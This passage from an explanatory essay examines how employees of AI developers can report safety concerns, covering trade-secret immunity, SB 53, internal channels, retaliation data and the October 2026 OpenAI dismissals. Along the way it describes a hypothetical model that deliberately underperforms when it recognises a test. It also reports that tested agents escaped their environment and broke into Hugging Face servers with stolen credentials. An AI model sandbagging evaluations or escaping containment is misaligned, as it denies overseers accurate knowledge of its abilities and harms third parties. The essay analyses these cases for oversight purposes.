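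The reply combines worries about OpenAI's lead and about what other people might do with its technology. A leaked training method would mainly hurt OpenAI, whereas a leaked recipe for a pathogen could hurt the public. California's SB 53 lets developers remove material from the documents they must publish if necessary to protect trade secrets, and it lists public safety and national security as separate grounds.

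### Who would be harmed

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company also has an interest in keeping its security arrangements and its customers' data private, although the customers have their own interest in that data.

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The engineer might come across a biological protocol, or the prompts that led a model to write working attack code. Some information is both hazardous and a company secret. For example, a map of the servers that hold a model's weights could help someone steal them and run the model without its safeguards.

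If an employee writes to an official who keeps her letter confidential, the company's trade secrets are fairly safe, because the official doesn't build AI models. The risk is greater if she emails an agency whose records anyone can request, since a competitor could ask for a copy. A newspaper story could destroy a trade secret, because the law stops protecting the secret once it is public.

Whether to share hazardous details depends on whether the recipient needs them and can store them securely. A government biologist with a secure system could check whether a protocol works, but a consumer-protection lawyer couldn't, and the copy in his ordinary inbox could be stolen. A journalist might sensibly decide not to print the protocol but would still have it on a laptop. An outside evaluator may be well equipped to handle the details, but the company may still object, as OpenAI did over information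 shared with the evaluator METR.

The same concern applies inside the company. Most managers don't need a biological protocol, and companies often hire outside firms to run their hotlines. OpenAI counts mishandling restricted data as misconduct, and this could include sending the data to the wrong colleague.

The company's interest in confidentiality is also easier to outweigh than the public's interest in keeping dangerous technical detail secret. If the company has broken the law, its wish to hide this deserves little weight, and a court can order compensation for the loss of a legitimate secret. But nobody can take back a working recipe for a weapon once it is disclosed, and it endangers the public the engineer is trying to protect.

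### The trade-secret immunity

American law already allows people to give trade secrets to officials in confidence. Congress created the current immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2021), a person isn't liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets both of these conditions:

- She makes it in confidence, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney.
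- She makes it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She can also put a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public.

The engineer could therefore send the release records to the attorney general's staff in confidence, even if they contain trade secrets, or show them to her own lawyer first. She only needs to suspect a violation, and she doesn't have to tell her employer. Before 2016, the exception for reports to government applied only if the recipient had lawful authority over the violation. Congress dropped that condition, so she would keep the exception even if she chose the wrong agency.

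Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover confidential information, or have those contracts refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that doesn't do this can't recover legal fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) if it later sues the employee under the federal law. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose, although SB 53 generally excludes them.

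Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2018) describes the first case in which a judge applied the immunity, *Christian v. Lannett*. A dismissed manager had sued for discrimination, and her former employer counterclaimed that she had kept trade secrets and disclosed some to her lawyer. The court found that the immunity covered the disclosure to her lawyer, which she had made under a court order. The case offers only limited guidance to someone who writes to a regulator on her own initiative. Wallerstein and Stabile report in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* that the immunity has also defeated a claim under state trade secret law.

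The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, campaign groups or private evaluators, unless the recipient is acting as the whistleblower's attorney. It doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials either, so an engineer in California who sent trade secrets to the UK's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office would need some other protection. The immunity is also only from trade secret law. Her employer might still sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, though California's whistleblower laws would make that difficult if they protected her report. The U.S. Code also expressly leaves people liable for unlawful access, so she could still be liable if she used a colleague's password to open the release records.

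The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't apply if the engineer thinks the odd logs show that the model hid its abilities but can't identify a law that anyone has broken. SB 53's ban on retaliation might protect her if she is a covered employee reporting a catastrophic danger, but she would have to persuade a court that a trade secrets lawsuit counts as retaliation.

Disclosing classified material is riskier for an employee than disclosing trade secrets. A developer that works for defence agencies may hold classified test results, and the trade-secret immunity doesn't permit employees to disclose them. An employee who emailed them to a state hotline could be committing a crime, even if the results proved that the company had broken the law. She would need a channel approved for classified information. SB 53 may not help, because it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts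 with the terms of a federal contract.

### Two versions of the engineer's report

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the report contains less. Suppose the engineer, still worried about the missing hacking test, writes this to the attorney general:

> I believe my company released its new model without testing its hacking ability. To show how serious this is, I attach the 40 prompts we used on the previous version and the attack that version wrote against a hospital records system. The system's maker hasn't fixed the flaw yet. I also attach our customer list and a description of how we protect the model's weights.

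She could write this instead:

> My company's published safety framework commits it to testing every new model's hacking ability before release. The company released a model on Saturday 30 January 2027. On Monday 1 February I searched the release records and found no results for this test. The results may be filed under the model's working name, or the team may have relied on results from an earlier version. The records are in the release folder of the evaluations database, and the head of evaluations can explain them. I have left out test prompts and model outputs, which the company has, because they could help an attacker.

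The shorter attachment list makes the report better as well as safer. An investigator learns what the company promised, when it released the model, what is missing and where to look. The attack on the hospital system, though alarming, doesn't show whether anyone tested the new model. If the state later had to warn people, the attorney general could get the customer list from the company.

The last two sentences borrow from SB 53's rule for companies. A developer that removes something from a published document must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. An employee can preserve the full version by leaving the originals where they are, which also reduces the risk that her employer will accuse her of taking documents. If she suspects that someone will delete the records, she can say so and give the file names, and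 the attorney general can tell the company to preserve them.

### When a report becomes too thin

A report can also leave out too much. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is "too vague". It gives staff no comparable guidance about which technical details to omit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) goes further, but it applies to outside security researchers rather than staff. Anthropic asks them to do only the minimum needed to demonstrate a flaw and to keep the details from third parties until they hear from the company. The first request would also suit an employee's report, but the second wouldn't, because making an employee wait for the company's word before contacting a regulator would be close to an exhaustion requirement.

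Reporting the missing test requires almost no technical detail, but reporting the odd logs requires more. If the engineer writes only that the score looks suspiciously low, an official can't tell her from someone with a grudge against the testing team. She could add that in 14 of 60 tasks the model wrote that it was probably in a test and then gave up, and that the previous version had completed the same tasks. These details give an expert something to check without explaining how to carry out any of the attacks.

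Sometimes the evidence for a concern is itself dangerous. If an employee believes that a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, an expert has to read them to check. But the expert doesn't have to be the first person to read the employee's letter. In it, she can describe the type of danger, say who inside the company has seen the output, and offer to send the rest through a secure channel if an expert asks for it.

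This works only if the recipient can reply. The EU AI Office's secure inbox allows replies, so her first message there can be short. Someone who posts an unsigned letter has one chance to be convincing, and may be tempted to include everything.

### How authorities protect what they receive

A covered employee in California can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline to make a report under SB 53. California *Labor Code section 1102.7* (2004) requires the attorney general, or the agency that takes over the call, to keep the information confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and her employer. The section sets no such duty for any investigation that follows. LawAI writes that the state's outside channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality, which seems too strong for the initial review of a hotline call.

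The California Legislature further protected covered employees' reports by exempting them from the Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. It explained that such reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety" if made public. A competitor therefore can't get the engineer's letter just by requesting it. But the exemption applies only to reports made under SB 53's own whistleblower provisions. If an employee who isn't covered reports a violation under the older section 1102.5, that report might need another exemption to stay confidential.

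The attorney general may still send her letter to the Legislature, the governor, federal bodies or other state agencies. He must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when he does so, but he may send it anyway. SB 53 has a stricter rule that limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but it covers reports about developers' internal use of their models, not letters like hers. The engineer should therefore assume that people she didn't choose will read what she writes.

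California's Office of Emergency Services also has a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A missing test isn't one of those incidents, so the hotline would suit her better.

The security of a report can depend on which of an agency's channels an insider uses. According to the Law Society of Ireland, the Commission promised "the highest level" of confidentiality and data protection when the EU's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool, and said that the tool used encryption. But companies that build products on other developers' models send their complaints to the office by email, with a signed form and contact details. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* warns that this channel isn't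 anonymous and directs insiders to the tool.

Less is known about whether officials could handle a hazardous report. In 2025, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for an earlier version of SB 53. The estimate covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus some money for outside consultants. The consultants could include a biologist, but a secretary might receive a dangerous protocol long before a biologist saw it. LawAI thinks that both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need access to more specialised expertise.

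The federal government's capacity to handle reports securely is even harder to judge, because SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without naming one. Luskin (2025) criticises this omission in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An employee can't check whether an agency has a secure system until she knows which agency to contact.

### Whether telling the company first makes a report safer

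Weak security at an agency is a good reason to keep attack code out of a letter to it, but not much of a reason to make the engineer write to Compliance first. A simple internal-first rule would still let her send the code to Compliance on Monday and to a newspaper on Tuesday, when it would be just as dangerous.

The order of reporting matters when the company can fix a flaw before other people learn about it. Suppose she had found a phrase that switched off the misuse filter on a model already in public use. She should tell the company immediately, because anyone who learned the phrase could use it until the filter was repaired. But she could write to the attorney general the same day, say that the filter has a serious flaw, and leave out the phrase. The danger justifies withholding the phrase until the repair, but not delaying the whole report. In the case of the missing test, there is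 no such detail to withhold.

Trade secrets give the company a somewhat different, and fair, reason to prefer internal reports. If an internal report solves the problem, no one has to disclose a secret outside the company. But the company risks little when an official receives the information in confidence, and Congress didn't make the immunity for such disclosures depend on telling the employer first. The company has a much stronger case for asking staff to try another route before they give its secrets to a newspaper.

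Even the staff who signed the 2024 open letter agreed that people raising concerns should "avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". They also accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public, but they wanted that process to send reports to regulators and an independent expert organisation as well as the board.

A developer worried about hazardous details can write a rule about the details themselves. The rule could require staff to leave attack code, biological protocols and ways around safeguards out of a first report to anyone, and explain how to send them securely if a qualified investigator asks. Under that rule, the engineer could send her letter about the missing results on the day she found the gap, but she could not send the letter with the hospital attack attached, even if she had told Compliance a month earlier.

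## How internal channels can delay, bury or expose a report

Suppose the engineer leaves out everything an attacker could use and sends her letter about the missing hacking test to her company's compliance team on Monday 1 February 2027. The company could take too long to deal with it, or close the matter without finding out whether anyone ran the test. The letter could also identify her, even if she doesn't sign it.

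### Delay

At OpenAI, her wait depends on how Compliance classifies the letter. If Compliance classifies it as a report of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it by Wednesday and send an update by 3 March. If Compliance classifies it as an AI safety concern, OpenAI sets no dates but promises that Compliance will follow up and tell her when the review has ended.

The deadlines should apply to the missing test if someone skipped it on purpose, or if it was part of the framework that SB 53 requires, because a violation of law is misconduct. They may not apply if a busy team forgot a voluntary commitment. On Monday she doesn't know which happened. OpenAI assigns an investigation team to any "credible allegation of a potential legal or policy violation", so if she thinks the gap may breach SB 53, she should say so in the first paragraph of her report.

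OpenAI's 30-day deadline is only for an update, and the company sets no date for finishing an investigation. A month may be reasonable for the problems that compliance teams usually handle. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and where the end date was known, it typically lasted about three years. But a month is a long time when the concern is about a model that customers are already using.

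Suppose she works at Anthropic and the missing test measures how well a model can automate research, a risk that the Responsible Scaling Policy covers. The policy commits Anthropic to "promptly investigate" reports of noncompliance but doesn't specify a number of days. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. Until then, the directors may hear about the report only in a quarterly update. If the last update was at the end of January, they might not hear about it until the end of April.

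SB 53 guarantees at least monthly updates to covered employees who report anonymously. The updates must cover the investigation and the company's response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to these updates, though the legal duty applies anyway. The duty prevents months of silence, but a company could comply by telling an employee three months in a row that the review was continuing.

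The engineer can write to the attorney general while she waits, because neither company requires the internal review to finish before someone reports outside. If a developer added that requirement to procedures like these, it could keep a concern inside the company for as long as it left the review open.

### Burial

A company can also answer promptly without resolving the concern. When OpenAI investigates misconduct, it gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether they broke a law or a policy. It handles safety concerns through a different procedure, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation". If Compliance and subject experts find that the right people had enough information, they can treat the concern as a business or policy decision made with "appropriate stakeholder involvement".

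The engineer also worries that the model recognised its hacking test and deliberately underperformed. Compliance asks the head of evaluations, who replies that his team saw the odd logs, discussed them and accepted the low score. Because the right people had the information, Compliance can close the review without anyone rerunning the test. Everyone has acted in good faith, but the company still doesn't know whether the model was hiding its abilities.

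There is a reasonable argument for this procedure. Safety researchers often disagree, and a company couldn't release anything if each disagreement led to a formal investigation. A compliance officer is also badly placed to overrule an evaluations team on a technical question. OpenAI is honest in warning staff that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

How well the procedure works depends heavily on who the subject experts are. If they come from the team that accepted the score, they will be reviewing their own decision. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but doesn't mention such a check for safety concerns. AIWI found it unclear whether the experts are internal or external. It also found no way to appeal, and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.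 Compliance can escalate a concern to the committee, which is a real safeguard if Compliance uses it.

At Anthropic, the risk comes from one officer's powers. Reports of noncompliance go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to AIWI's account of the company's December 2025 reporting policy. This officer also approves relevant deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", as Anthropic puts it. If the engineer reports a missing test, the officer could close her report by deciding that the policy never required the test for that model. He might be right, but he would be interpreting a rule he may have applied when he approved the release.

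Anthropic lets staff report to people other than the officer, including an executive who doesn't report to him. A board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct. (AIWI reported that under the December 2025 policy, such reports went to Anthropic's president.) If the engineer writes only that the results are missing, her report might seem to be about the testing team, so to get this protection she might have to add that the officer approved the release without them, which would make the report clearly about him as well.

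Anthropic also makes it hard to deny that a report arrived. It promises to document each report and its findings, and its quarterly updates to the board include unsubstantiated reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. These measures are better at catching lost reports than wrong answers, because the firm does not review "substantive outcomes". It could confirm that the officer had recorded and answered the engineer's report but not check whether his answer was correct.

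SB 53 has a similar strength and weakness. Directors receive a quarterly summary, but they might learn from it only that an employee questioned a test score and the evaluations team confirmed the score, and a director would have to be curious to ask for the logs.

A company may be able to keep its discussions of a report secret by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with lawyers. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not rule out claiming this privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. If OpenAI did so, an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable to see what the company had concluded about her concern. AIWI also cites the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest.

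That advice seems too broad, because there is evidence that internal channels find real problems. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page asking developers to publish their policies, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines, and the same was true of serious lawsuits. The reports may have prevented trouble, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Either way, the result would be surprising if companies buried most of the reports they received. But internal channels vary in quality. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

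None of this shows how often AI developers bury reports. AIWI says no major developer publishes figures on how well its reporting system works. During a review with the evaluator METR, Anthropic informally shared some information about how staff use its system. A developer could publish how many reports it received, how long each took and how many led to a change without revealing secrets.

### Exposure

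OpenAI says it has no way to access metadata that could identify someone who reports anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line. Compliance can also ask the reporter questions through the line without learning who they are. But the details in a report can still identify the person who wrote it.

The engineer writes in her letter that she searched the release records on Monday 1 February. Suppose 40 people can open the folder that holds them, and its access log lists six who have done so since the model's release on Saturday. If only she opened it on Monday, the date identifies her. If she leaves out the date, someone with the log still has six names, and can rule out anyone who was responsible for the release and had no reason to complain about it. An investigator might look at the log just to check her account, without wanting to identify her.

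She has also talked to a colleague, who told her that the testing team had probably run out of time. He will remember that she asked, so he could guess who wrote a later anonymous report about the same thing. OpenAI's advice to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion makes this problem more likely, because someone who follows it has already told several people what worries her. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a pathway for informal questions about possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It could spare people a formal report when there is an innocent explanation, but a person who asks under her own name and dislikes the answer faces the same difficulty.

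The engineer can reduce the risk by writing only that the release records contain no results for the hacking test, which anyone with access could have noticed. This weakens the report, because compliance can't tell when she looked or whether someone has filed the results since. If her evidence were a remark made in a meeting of four people, she might have to choose between leaving it out and revealing that she was there.

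Confidentiality rules help less once an investigation begins. In the EU, OpenAI promises to share information that could identify a reporter, even indirectly, only with authorised staff, unless she explicitly consents or the law requires it. AIWI notes that this consent requirement appears only in the EU appendix. Elsewhere, the company shares information with a limited number of people who need it. In a misconduct case, these can include "the appropriate manager", who agrees the outcome with the investigator. If that manager also approved the release, he may recognise the reporter from the details.

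A company that receives an internal report also learns what an outside authority may soon ask about. If Compliance questions the testing team on Tuesday, the team might run the missing test on Wednesday and put the results in the folder. Customers would be safer, which is what the engineer wanted. But if the attorney general asked for the folder in March, it would look complete, and only the file dates would show that the company released the model before running the test. A dishonest manager could remove those dates. Evidence can also be lost innocently, for example if the company deletes its access logs every 30 days and nobody pauses the deletion. OpenAI treats failure to keep records under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve them) as misconduct, but its procedure for safety concerns has no step for issuing a hold.

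The company can also act against her in the meantime. National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* reports that 72% of surveyed employees who had experienced retaliation said it came within three weeks of their first report. For the engineer, that would be by 22 February, before OpenAI's first update was due even in a misconduct case. For certain complaints, such as harassment and retaliation, OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but it doesn't mention safety concerns among them.

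Some people in AI companies expect retaliation to be hard to prove. One anonymous insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when staff attended training on internal whistleblowing. This is one person's account of one unnamed company, but if it's accurate, an employee there could attract attention just by finding out how to report.

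Exposure is the hardest of the three failures to solve by loosening an internal-first rule. If the rule lets the engineer write to the attorney general as soon as she has emailed Compliance, a slow or dismissive review can't delay her outside report. But the company already has her email, and so does anyone Compliance forwards it to. A duty to notify the company also exposes her, because it identifies her to her employer when she reports outside. Only a rule that lets her report outside without telling the company avoids this.

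### Retaliation in 30 well-known cases

Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers gives some idea of what can happen to people whose employers find out. At least 17 faced retaliation, and the record was unclear in three more cases, so the rate was between 57% and 67%. At least 27% were harassed, at least 20% lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half the whistleblowers and helped those of a few.

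These rates are probably too high for whistleblowers in general. The sample comes from lists of famous, successful cases, and a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and all four got it at first, but two later lost it. People who stayed anonymous and kept their jobs are unlikely to appear on such lists. Beri and Baker also don't compare retaliation between people who reported internally first and those who started outside, so their rates can't show which route is safer.

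The sample is more informative about the move towards outside recipients, who received half of the first reports but at least 83% of the last. The sample's bias towards famous cases can't easily explain this move alone. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019), which treats whistleblowing as a long process with several rounds of reporting and found that people turned to more independent, external recipients at each step. Beri and Baker say that study didn't have the same bias.

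Burial is a plausible reason for the movement. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article on AI whistleblowing has worked with many whistleblowers. He says almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before approaching the media or legislators, though people whose managers fixed the problem would have had no reason to contact him.

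### The claim that 95% of retaliation cases began internally

AIWI wrote in December 2025 that 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, a much-repeated statistic that seems to show that going outside first is safer. It also cited the figure that three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally.

Taken together, the two figures suggest a large difference in risk. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, 750 of them internally first and 250 directly to an outsider, and 100 suffer retaliation. If 95 of those 100 had reported internally first, the risk for that group is 95 in 750, or 12.7%. For people who went directly outside, it is 5 in 250, or 2%. The ratio doesn't depend on how many people suffer retaliation:

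(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The two percentages almost certainly describe different populations, so they can't be compared to conclude that reporting internally first is about six times as dangerous.

The 95% probably comes from court decisions, not from the SEC. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues examined reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. In 19 of them, the retaliation was ruled illegal on the merits. The whistleblower had reported only internally in 18 of those 19 cases, or 95%, and both internally and externally in the other. In their wider set of 102 cases, 91% involved people punished only for internal reports, 5% only for reports to government, and 4% for both. Schweller (2024), in *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90%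 of Corporate Retaliation Cases*, reported the findings when the working paper came out. AIWI cited Kohn and colleagues a month after its December article, for the looser figure of over 90%.

The three-quarters figure describes people who received SEC awards, all of whom eventually reported to the SEC, whereas most of the people in the court cases had never reported to the government. The figure therefore excludes anyone who told only a manager. If such people are very common, the true share of reporters who start internally is well above 75%, and using that share in the calculation would give a different answer.

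| Share of all reporters who report internally first | Implied risk compared with going directly outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 97% | 0.6 times as high |

Nobody seems to know the true share. If the share were 97%, the same court data would imply that internal reporting is the safer choice. That figure isn't absurd if one counts every employee who ever raised a problem with a manager.

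The court data also have limits. There are only 19 cases, so one different outcome would move the headline figure by five percentage points. Cases that settled before a reported decision are missing. The period ended with *Digital Realty v. Somers*, which took Dodd-Frank's protection from people who report only internally, so the mix of cases may be different now. Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and he and his colleagues use the data to argue for changing the law. They are open about this, and the counts may well be right, but counts of lawsuits can't show how risky each route is unless we also know how many people took it.

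A simpler reason to expect few retaliation cases from outside reports is that an employer can punish only a report it knows about. Carlton Fields' *Record-Breaking SEC Whistleblower Awards Signal* observes that employers "rarely, if ever" learn that an employee has sent a tip to the SEC. The law firm was advising companies, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. Its observation suggests that reporting only to an authority can be much safer because the report stays secret, not because employers are more tolerant of it. A company that learns of an outside contact may still react badly.

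The engineer may also be exposed if she writes only to the attorney general, because his office will probably have to ask her company for the missing test results. Her managers would learn from the request that someone had noticed the gap, and they could open the same access log and find the same six names. She would be safer if the attorney general asked for all the model's safety tests at once, without mentioning the missing one.

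## Reports to safety institutes and outside evaluators

If the attorney general asks for the missing hacking test, the engineer's managers may guess that someone reported it. A safety institute or an outside evaluator could investigate without asking the company for anything, because the model is already on sale. Either could buy access like any other customer and test the model on hacking tasks. The engineer would have to tell them very little, perhaps only that this model's hacking ability deserved a closer look.

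A hacking test run on the public version of a model would be incomplete, because that version usually has safeguards that make it refuse many hacking requests. A low score might reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability. Testers generally need a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

Technical expertise is even more useful for the odd logs, in which the model wrote that it was probably in a test and then gave up. A lawyer would have to ask why that matters, but a good evaluator would already know and could suggest ways to disguise the tasks and run them again. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with access to their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its staff have probably read many logs like hers.

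Few of the organisations that can understand a report about AI safety have any legal power to act on it, and most whistleblower laws were written with regulators and police in mind.

### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both rely heavily on voluntary arrangements with developers to test unreleased models.

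Neither appears to have a public channel for concerns from developers' staff. The engineer could still write to them, but with no promise that they would reply or keep her name secret. The EU's AI Office is unusual in having technical staff, enforcement powers and a secure reporting tool for insiders.

American law probably protects some letters to CAISI. If the engineer works in California and has reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law, she can report it to a government agency, and CAISI is part of one. Federal trade-secret immunity should also cover a confidential letter about the suspected breach.

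Her position is weaker if she can't identify a breach. SB 53 protects covered employees who report certain catastrophic dangers to a "federal authority", and a company could argue that CAISI, a testing centre with no enforcement power, isn't one. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not settle this, because its list of recipients includes regulators and law enforcement agencies, and CAISI is arguably neither. The bill's sponsors could fix this by adding CAISI to the list.

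Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't appear to be a prescribed person, so an employee who writes to it has to meet the same further conditions as one who writes to a newspaper. She would probably meet them more easily, since a tribunal considers who received a disclosure when deciding whether it was reasonable. Still, it's odd that British law protects a worker more firmly for writing to the Health and Safety Executive, which might not understand the logs, than for writing to the government's own AI experts. Ministers could add the institute to the list of prescribed persons without a new Act.

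An engineer in San Francisco who wrote to the British institute would have the least protection. The trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, and a California court might decide that a foreign body doesn't count as a government agency under the state's law.

### What an institute could do with a report

If the institute already had an agreement to test the company's models, it could ask to repeat the hacking tests with tasks that looked less like tests. It wouldn't need to mention the engineer's letter, because evaluators often change their tasks. Repeating the tests could protect her better than a subpoena for the logs would. If the model then did much better, the institute could tell the company, and could alert other parts of government if the company did nothing.

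The company could also refuse, and the institute couldn't make it hand over the model or the logs. The institute depends on developers for access, and a developer that suspected its staff of writing to the institute might share less the next time. Officials would then have to weigh one employee's letter against their ability to test later models. They might reasonably prefer that a different agency receive reports and ask them for technical advice.

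A developer decides whether to discipline someone for reporting a danger that no law covers. It could reasonably say that reporting lines to government are a matter for governments, since the SEC's whistleblower programme works whatever a company claims to allow, and it isn't obvious why officials should get involved when a company breaks a voluntary promise. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to wait for a government to open a hotline. OpenAI could name both institutes among the authorities its staff are free to contact. Anthropic could extend its permission for reports to government from potential violations of law to serious dangers.

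### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Private evaluators are a different problem because some employees talk to them as part of their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, six days of access, which critics considered too little.

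Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, that Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, ran an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted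 messaging app.

OpenAI suspected three employees of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

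A week later, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports, the researchers published a four-page letter addressed to three OpenAI bodies, including the board's safety committee. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information* and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI might use the affair to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access.

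The researchers described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in Turner, Scorah and Koch's 2026 commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

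The reason OpenAI gave Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Turner and colleagues, she said the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. She said she had opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

On 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals on X. It said it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as CBS News reports, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it didn't connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

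On 29 October, soon after the dismissals, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public, and none of the researchers appears to have sued.

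### What isn't publicly known

OpenAI hasn't published the rules it says the researchers broke or described what each of them did. News reports differ on what information was involved. Free Press Journal mentions model designs, while a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan says that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It's also unclear how the suspicions about Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood, relate to the complaint about METR that Korbak says he heard.

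The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve. People use them for ordinary privacy, so using them doesn't show that anyone leaked a secret. But if the messages are gone, the researchers can't easily prove that they followed the rules.

Both sides could also be partly right. OpenAI might have authorised Korbak to discuss the Hugging Face attack with METR but not something else that came up in the same conversation. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. But METR's investigation must have required some non-public information, so they presumably mean information they weren't allowed to share. Without seeing the terms of METR's access, an outsider can't tell whether Korbak broke an existing rule or OpenAI imposed one afterwards.

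OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, though he said its contents were harmless. According to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary on his account, he said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written a memo about its security. If so, OpenAI punished him more harshly for a real or supposed breach of confidentiality because he had also raised a concern. That would be hard to detect from a statement that cites only the breach. But this is his account, and it can't show why OpenAI fired three other people two years later.

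The researchers had reportedly campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible and open to outside scrutiny, so the order of reports doesn't seem to have been the issue in 2026. An internal-first rule would not have covered what they could then say to METR or Redwood.

### Whether the law should protect reports to private groups

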